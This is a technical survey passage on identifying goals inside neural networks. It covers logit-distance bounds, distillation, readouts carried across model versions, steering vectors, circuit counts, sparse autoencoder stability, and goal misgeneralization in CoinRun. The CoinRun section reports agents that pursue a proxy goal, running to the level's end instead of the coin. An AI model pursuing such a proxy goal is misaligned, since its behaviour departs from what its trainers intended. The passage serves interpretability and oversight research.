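A distance based on log-probabilities can account for improbable outputs. Nielsen and colleagues define one that takes the logarithm of each output's probability, rescales it by how much the log-odds of that output against a reference output vary across inputs, and measures how much the difference between the two networks' rescaled values varies. The main term of the distance is the largest such value over all outputs. Adding similar terms with inputs and outputs exchanged, along with a few small corrections, makes the distance a true metric, so the distance from network A to network C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

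If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2d\varepsilon$. This bound is informative only if $\varepsilon<1/(2d)$. That threshold is 0.25 in two dimensions, whereas the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. At width 768, the threshold would be 0.00065.

On an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs and a two-dimensional last layer, widening the other layers from 16 to 256 units lowered both the mean distance between networks and its spread, and their representations became more similar. Roeder and colleagues had also found that image networks became more linearly related as they grew from 64 to 8,192 hidden units. Neither study gives a width at which the difference would become negligible for a language model.

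In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. Shift the output vectors so that they average to zero, and let $u(x)$ be the list of scores $f(x)\cdot g(y)$. The logit distance $D$ is given by

$$D^2=\mathbb E_x\|u_A(x)-u_B(x)\|^2$$

and the mean canonical correlation is at least

$$1-\frac{D^2}{d\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the $d$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of A's scores, which must be positive. In the four-output example, $D^2=2\rho^2$ and $\mu=\rho^2$, so the bound is 0 at every length, while the true value is 0.5. Longer output vectors make the KL divergence vanish without improving this guarantee.

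A small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance if neither network gives any output a probability below some $\tau<1/3$. In that case

$$D^2\le\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most $1/50{,}000$, so the factor is at least about 23 million. Real language models assign many tokens far smaller probabilities, which makes the factor larger.

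Nielsen and colleagues also prove that if a linear readout of A's last layer gives the probabilities of some concept, a readout refitted on B can match them with an error that $D^2$ bounds. One can reach this bound without refitting. Write A's readout as a combination of its output vectors, $w=\sum_y a_y\,g_A(y)$, and use the same coefficients in B, $w'=\sum_y a_y\,g_B(y)$. Then

$$w'\cdot f_B(x)-w\cdot f_A(x)=\sum_y a_y\big(u_B(x)_y-u_A(x)_y\big)$$

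so the score changes little if the logits change little and the coefficients are small. The outputs serve as shared labels here. In the four-output example, using the smallest possible coefficients, the readout $(1,1)$ translates to itself. The readout $(-1,1)$ translates to $(0,0)$, which correctly indicates that B has no linear readout for that goal.

### Students that match a teacher's predictions

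The difference between the two measures is useful in distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. The usual method minimizes the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with minimizing the squared or absolute differences between their logits.

On CIFAR-100, an image task with 100 classes, all the students had similar accuracy, between 48.0% and 49.3%, but their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.52 for the KL students and about 0.77 for the logit students. On a small artificial task, these correlations were 0.58 and 0.999.

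They also trained teachers on bird images so that a linear readout of the last layer could identify one of 33 attributes, such as the color of the crest. The KL students learned to name the type of bird, but linear readouts of their last layers identified the attribute only slightly more often than the 3% expected by chance. In the students that matched absolute logit differences, attribute accuracy was 17 percentage points below the teacher's. If a goal were encoded like these attributes, a KL student could copy the teacher's behavior on its task without keeping the teacher's linear readout of the goal.

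However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance. On the bird images and the artificial task, the logit students ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence, so part of their advantage probably comes from easier optimization.

### Earlier layers

Researchers usually look for goals in the middle of a network, not in its last layer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extend the theory to earlier layers. They call a representation $\varepsilon$-nearly identifiable up to a group if, for any two weight settings that minimize the loss, some member $h$ of the group satisfies

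$$\|f_A(x)-h(f_B(x))\|\le\varepsilon$$

for practically every input.

Split a network at the chosen layer into an encoder, which produces the activation, and a decoder, which turns it into the output. Assume that all optimal networks have the same outputs, and that their decoders stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$. The activations are then nearly identifiable up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with

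$$\varepsilon=c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2}$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ are constants that do not depend on the model. If the decoders preserved distances exactly, one could go from A's activations to the shared outputs and back through B's decoder without changing any distance, and only a rotation, reflection or shift does that. The square root makes the guarantee weaken quickly as the decoders start to distort distances. A distortion of 1% gives $\varepsilon=0.14\,c\Delta$, and 10% gives $0.46\,c\Delta$.

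Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on the decoder is hard to test, although several common training techniques bring networks closer to meeting it. A decoder violates the condition if its output doesn't depend on part of the activation, as in the two small networks that Ainsworth and colleagues constructed. The theorem also assumes that the outputs are equal. Its tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for distortion in the decoder, not for differences in predictions.

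They also prove that independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the coordinates are as independent as possible, can reduce the remaining freedom to reorderings and sign flips. The new error is a constant times $\varepsilon$ plus another constant times $\varepsilon^2$, and both constants depend on how the activations are distributed.

### Symmetries combine exactly, but tolerances add up

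Exact symmetries form a group, so applying any number of them in sequence is also an exact symmetry, and the first and last networks produce the same output on every input.

Agreement within a tolerance is not transitive. If three networks give an event probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, the first and second agree to within 0.05, as do the second and third, but the first and third differ by 0.08. Under a true metric such as the logit distance, networks separated by $n$ steps of size $\varepsilon$ are at most $n\varepsilon$ apart. The KL divergence does not obey this bound. For two possible outcomes, take the predictions $(0.5,0.5)$, $(0.25,0.75)$ and $(0.1,0.9)$. The divergence is 0.14 from the first to the second and 0.09 from the second to the third, but 0.51 from the first to the third.

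Guarantees about representations weaken faster than the distance $D$ grows, because the bound on the mean canonical correlation contains $D^2$. If the bound guarantees a correlation of at least 0.999 after one step, it guarantees only 0.9 after ten steps of the same size and nothing after 32.

Closeness also depends on which inputs one averages over. In the four-output example with $\rho=10$, the divergence is 0.00045 on all four inputs. Suppose a new input has the activation $(-0.71,0.71)$ in both networks. Network A splits its probability between outputs 2 and 3, while B splits it between outputs 2 and 4, so the divergence is about 7. If an exact symmetry related the networks, their predictions would be equal on every input, including this one.

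### A readout carried through successive models

Suppose somebody finds a goal readout $w_0$ in one model and wants to keep track of the goal through $n$ later versions. Let $h_i(x)$ be the activation in version $i$, and let $M_i$ be the fitted alignment map to the next version, with error $e_i(x)$:

$$h_{i+1}(x)=M_ih_i(x)+e_i(x),\qquad w_{i+1}=(M_i^{-1})^\top w_i$$

Each step then adds $w_{i+1}\cdot e_i(x)$ to the score, and over the whole chain

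$$w_n\cdot h_n(x)-w_0\cdot h_0(x)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}w_{i+1}\cdot e_i(x)$$

If each step shifts the score by 0.1 in the same direction, 25 steps shift it by 2.5. If the shifts are independent and average zero, the total is typically about 0.5. Comparing each version only with its predecessor would show a difference of about 0.1. Comparing a later version's scores with the original scores on a saved set of inputs would reveal the accumulated error on those inputs, but not on new kinds of input that only the later versions receive.

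Maps that are not rotations can magnify the errors. If every map halves the activations along one axis, the readout's weight on that axis doubles at each step and is 1,024 times as large after ten steps. The same activation error along that axis then changes the score 1,024 times as much.

When predictions are only close, translating a readout from A to C directly can give a different result from translating it through B. With exact symmetries, both routes give the same scores on every input. In the four-output example, let C be identical to A, and translate by keeping the coefficients on the output vectors. Translating $(-1,1)$ directly gives $(-1,1)$, which is correct. Translating it to B gives $(0,0)$, which remains $(0,0)$ when translated to C. The goal is lost even though all three networks make practically the same predictions and C represents the goal as well as A does. Keeping the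 original network and translating directly from it to the latest version avoids this loss, but the direct map may fit poorly if the two networks have become very different.

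## Locating a goal inside a network

Every translation so far has started from a readout or steering direction already found in the first network. Finding that direction is a separate problem, because several descriptions of a goal can fit the same evidence. If a researcher picks the wrong description, even a perfect alignment map will transfer the wrong goal to the next network.

Take two hidden units whose values $z_1$ and $z_2$ have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation $\rho=0.99$ on the training data. Suppose that one tracks closeness to the cheese in a maze and the other tracks closeness to the top-right corner, where the cheese usually is. The readouts $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ differ by $z_1-z_2$, whose root-mean-square size is

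$$\sqrt{\mathbb E(z_1-z_2)^2}=\sqrt{2-2\rho}$$

The two readouts differ by 0.14 on the training data and by 1.41 in new mazes, where the cheese can be anywhere and the two units are uncorrelated. The choice of readout therefore determines whether the goal is the cheese or the corner, whereas with exact duplicate units the readouts would match on every input and the choice wouldn't matter.

More training data would eventually distinguish the readouts, but slowly. Suppose the true score is one of the two units plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Identifying the right unit with a 2% chance of error takes about 200 examples from the training data, but only two from mazes where the units are uncorrelated. A fit that penalizes large weights would give each unit about half the weight. The resulting score is off by 0.07 on the training data and by 0.71 on the uncorrelated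 data, whichever unit is right.

### Steering vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering directions are even less certain. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of a model's output scores (its logits) with respect to an activation $h$ on prompt $x$. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, the new scores are approximately

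$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha J(x)v$$

If $v_0$ is in the null space of $J(x)$, meaning $J(x)v_0=0$, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect on the outputs to first order. For example, if the outputs depend only on the first two of three coordinates, $(1,2,0)$ and $(1,2,5)$ have the same effect.

The algebra is correct, but it applies only if the null space of $J(x)$ contains a nonzero vector. A language model has far more possible tokens than stream coordinates, so $J(x)$ could have full rank, which would leave only $v_0=0$. $J(x)$ also changes with the prompt, and a steering vector has to work on many prompts, so $v_0$ would have to lie in the null space of $J(x)$ for all of them.

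Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference-of-means vector $v$ from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They steered the model with $v$, then with $v$ plus a random vector perpendicular to it, and used classifiers to score the resulting texts. They compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

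With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was below 0.2 for all five traits in both models, at about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. These values are close to the roughly 0.11 that sampling noise alone would produce with 100 independent scores per condition. With 50 random vectors per trait, seven of the ten averages (one per trait in each model) stayed below 0.2, and the other three were between 0.24 and 0.29.

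### Do the random vectors lie in a null space?

A random vector would pass this test even in a network with no null space. Suppose that adding $\delta$ to the activation changes a trait by $u\cdot\delta$, where $u$ is a unit vector. A unit steering vector that has a cosine of 0.5 with $u$ raises the trait by 0.5. A random unit vector typically changes it by only about 0.016, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The random vector may still have large effects on the rest of the output.

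The paper's measurements of the logits suggest that it does. The perpendicular vector added in this test was as long as $v$. It shifted the logits 85% to 105% as much as steering with $v$ did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. To first order, a vector in the null space would not have shifted them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that adding a perpendicular vector to $v$ shifted the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing $v$ with a random vector did. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to $v$, so replacing $v$ with one of the same length moves the activation about $\sqrt2$ times as far as adding a perpendicular one does. A network equally sensitive in every direction would therefore give a ratio of about $1/\sqrt2=0.71$, and the five values for Qwen are close to this, between 0.67 and 0.73. The lower values for Llama are what one would expect if $v$ affects the logits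 more than a random vector does.

They estimate the size of the null space from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts. This measures the directions in which activations vary, not the directions to which later layers are sensitive, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the connection between the two. If they used one activation per prompt, the covariance has rank at most 199, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look empty even if the network used them.

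Another test compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. The two vectors had cosines between $-0.54$ and $0.32$, yet $d$ never exceeded 0.25 in size. The simplest explanation is that neither vector moved the traits much at the strength tested, so the small differences are not good evidence that the vectors are interchangeable. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing it would reverse the component's effect. If the component had a strong effect, about half of the ten comparisons should therefore have shown a large difference.

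One result is evidence against this. When the researchers varied the kind of prompt, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to derive the vector. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores for these traits, but $d$ already divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so noisier scores should make it smaller.

Steering vectors are still not unique, because to first order, every vector $v$ with the same value of $u\cdot v$ changes the trait equally. In a 4,096-dimensional space, these vectors form a 4,095-dimensional family. Most of them differ in their side effects, so measuring other outputs can narrow the choice.

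When Sadeghi and Becker held side effects fixed, a direction partway between the discriminant and the difference of means steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means. The advantage shrank or disappeared when they fitted and tested the directions on matched texts, so the best direction depends partly on the data.

An alignment map translates the whole vector from the first network to the second, including components that have no effect on the trait in the first but may have some effect in the second.

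### How many circuits fit one small network?

A goal is also part of a computation, so one might try to locate it by finding the algorithm that uses it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) tested whether the usual criteria identify only one algorithm. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network is small enough for them to list every circuit (a subset of its units and connections).

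Researchers started from the network and looked for circuits that give the right answers on their own, then for ways to label each unit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent labelings each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could stand for each algorithm's variables. A match counted only if changing the units changed the output as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

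A network built by hand shows how several answers can pass. Let $s=x_1+x_2$ and

$$f=\tfrac13\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(s)+2-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)\big]$$

| Inputs | $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)$ | Output | Output without the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $-0.67$ |

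If any output above 0.5 counts as 1, the network still computes XOR without its first unit, so there are at least two perfect circuits. In the full network, the first unit takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It acts as OR with a threshold of 0.5 and as AND with a threshold of 1.5. Both labels are consistent because the other two units already determine the answer.

But the unit computes a sum, and each label records part of that sum. Some of the conflicting labelings that Méloux and colleagues counted may arise from forcing a graded quantity into two values. Intervening on the network also helps in choosing a circuit. If the inputs are 0 and 1, setting the first unit to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.67, so the network uses that unit, although a circuit without it passes. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

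The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labeled circuit. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts may not extend to large models. XOR has only four inputs, so it places few constraints on an explanation. The number of explanations fell as a network had to compute more gates at once, up to about four. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which should rule out many candidate explanations, but it also has far more units from which to form them.

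### Sparse autoencoders as a choice of axes

A sparse autoencoder is one proposal for choosing which directions to examine. It approximates each activation as

$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_id_i$$

where the $d_i$ are the directions in its dictionary, usually many more than the stream has coordinates, and only a few of the coefficients $z_i$ are nonzero for any input. Researchers call the entries features and hope that each has a single meaning. If the stream is rotated, rotating the dictionary with it leaves every coefficient unchanged. A statement such as "the feature for cheese is active" could therefore survive a change of axes that would scatter a single coordinate over many.

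A sparse autoencoder's features have no natural order, so feature 17 of one autoencoder need not match feature 17 of another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights and paired their features with the Hungarian algorithm. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

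Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. A smaller pair trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a single training run can miss meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activations, but not a universal list of what the model uses.

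Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that much higher consistency is possible. With TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest coefficients, they reached an average absolute cosine of 0.80 over all matched features on language-model activations. This conflicts less with the lower figures than it seems to. If 60% of features matched with a cosine of 0.97 and the rest with 0.55, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass a threshold of 0.7.

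They also adapt a uniqueness theorem from the older field of dictionary learning. The dictionary is unique up to order and scale if the reconstruction is exact, no two different sets of coefficients with at most $k$ nonzero entries give the same activation, and the data include suitable combinations of features. The number of examples in the theorem is

$$k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

for a dictionary of $F$ features. With $F=16{,}384$ and $k=64$, that number has 363 digits. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness at any realistic scale.

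### Features that move and planes that stay

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later studied which features fail to recur by training 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training on ten times as many tokens reduced that 10% only to about 8%.

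Removing these unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones because they are used less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings. This is mildly encouraging for locating goals, which should depend on more than word fragments.

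Many of the unstable features also lay in a subspace that recurred across runs. To see how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the autoencoders learned different directions within it in different runs. If a goal lay in such a plane, a researcher could reliably report the plane but not a specific feature within it. The experiment shows that this mechanism can make features unstable, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

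Even a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable coefficients, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Let the dictionary contain $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.71,0.71)$, and allow two nonzero coefficients. Then

$$(2,1)=2d_1+d_2\approx d_1+1.41\,d_3$$

Two autoencoders could share this dictionary but give feature 1 different values, 2 in the first and 1 in the second. A goal defined as "feature 1 above 1.5" would then be met only in the first. The paper shows that the coefficients are nearly unique if features that occur together are close to perpendicular, and it modifies the TopK design to make it more stable.

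Other designs change the training to reduce the ambiguity. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the features an order during training, which removes some of the freedom to shuffle them. In the GPT-2 experiments, an older design that penalizes the sum of the coefficients had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Some conclusions hold even when the dictionary is unstable. In networks trained to solve differential equations, *PhysSAE* (2026) found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features from different runs, but its measure of causal localization was stable across separately trained networks.

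An interpretable description is not enough to confirm a feature. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic descriptions could still score well. It is therefore worth training a second autoencoder before transferring a goal feature, to see whether the feature appears again.

### A coin at the end of the level

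All these methods look for a goal in one network's internals. A different difficulty arises when two goals would have earned the same reward throughout training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

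They formalize the inference from behavior to goals with Bayes' rule. For a reward function $R$ and an observed path $\tau$,

$$P(R\mid\tau)\propto P(\tau\mid R)\,P(R)$$

On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" give every path the same reward, so each path has the same probability under both goals. Watching more of these levels therefore doesn't change the goals' relative odds from their prior value. The reward is also the same for both goals during the agent's own training, so which one it learns depends on which is easier to learn with its network and optimizer.

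A small change in the training data removed most of the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it, so scores must be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level collected it in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed randomly, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* notes that even this small advantage could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

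Moving the coin doesn't fully reveal the replacement goal, because the agent might be running to the right or towards the tall wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues report further tests that favor "move right". They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, where "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" called for the same behavior. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

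The CoinRun experiments also showed that one agent can contain more than one candidate goal. The agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies for the coin. A probe for expected reward might therefore locate the critic's goal instead of the actor's, which determines what the agent does.

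### Inside the maze network

The maze network of Mini and colleagues comes from the same series of experiments. They first studied when the agent goes for the cheese and when it goes for the corner. They could predict the choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including how far the cheese is from the point where the two routes separate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Neither target alone describes the network's goal, so a complete description has to say when the agent pursues each one.

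They picked out the 11 cheese-tracking channels by eye. To test them, they ran the network on a second maze, copied the values of those channels into its run on the first, and checked whether the most likely action changed at the point of decision. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influence behavior mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information that affects the choice.

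To measure how well they could redirect the agent, the researchers edited the channels to point at each square of a maze in turn and took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path to that square. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. For a ten-step path, a geometric mean of 0.647 gives a 1.3% chance of following the whole path without deviating, and 0.695 gives 2.6%. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach.

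These edits probably changed the network's information about where the cheese is (the state $s$, in de Blanc's terms) and not its attraction to cheese (the utility function $U$). The edited network sometimes ignored the marked square, just as the original sometimes ignores cheese. Translating the 11 channels would not be enough to transfer the goal to another agent, because an agent trained to avoid cheese would also need channels that track it. This agent seeks the cheese because of how later layers use those channels.

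### What experiments can separate

Interventions can also produce activations unlike any the network produced in training. Suppose we raise $z_1$ by 1 and hold $z_2$ fixed to see which of the two correlated units the later layers use. On the training data, the difference between the units has a standard deviation of 0.14, so this edit shifts it by about seven standard deviations. The later layers' response to such an unusual activation may reveal little about how they behave on real inputs. New environments avoid this problem because the network itself produces the activations, but they change many things at once and don't show which units matter.

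The table compares what the two kinds of experiment can do.

| Rival descriptions | New inputs | Interventions on activations |
|---|---|---|
| "Reach the coin" or "reach the right end" | Separate them once the coin moves | Can separate them if both positions have known representations |
| Which channels carry the cheese's position to the output | Cannot tell | Can tell, at least in part |
| Two steering vectors with the same effect on one trait | May show different effects on other prompts | Separate them if their other effects differ |
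| Readouts of two exact duplicate units | Never separate them | An edit to one unit makes them differ, but nothing in the weights makes either one correct |
| The same goal in two relabeled copies of a network | Never separate the copies | Give matching results once the edit is relabeled too |

CoinRun can also test methods for locating goals, because training can determine the first row in advance. One could train one agent with the coin always at the end and another with the coin placed at random, confirm from their behavior that they pursue different targets, and then apply the method to both. If the method identifies a coin-seeking goal in the first agent, it has detected a representation of the coin rather than the agent's goal.

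No such check is possible for the last row, because two relabeled copies give the same output on every input and we cannot tell from behavior which one we are watching. Inspecting their internals gives a different readout for each, but both readouts describe the same goal. In contrast, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" are different goals, even if the coin has been at the right end of every level played.
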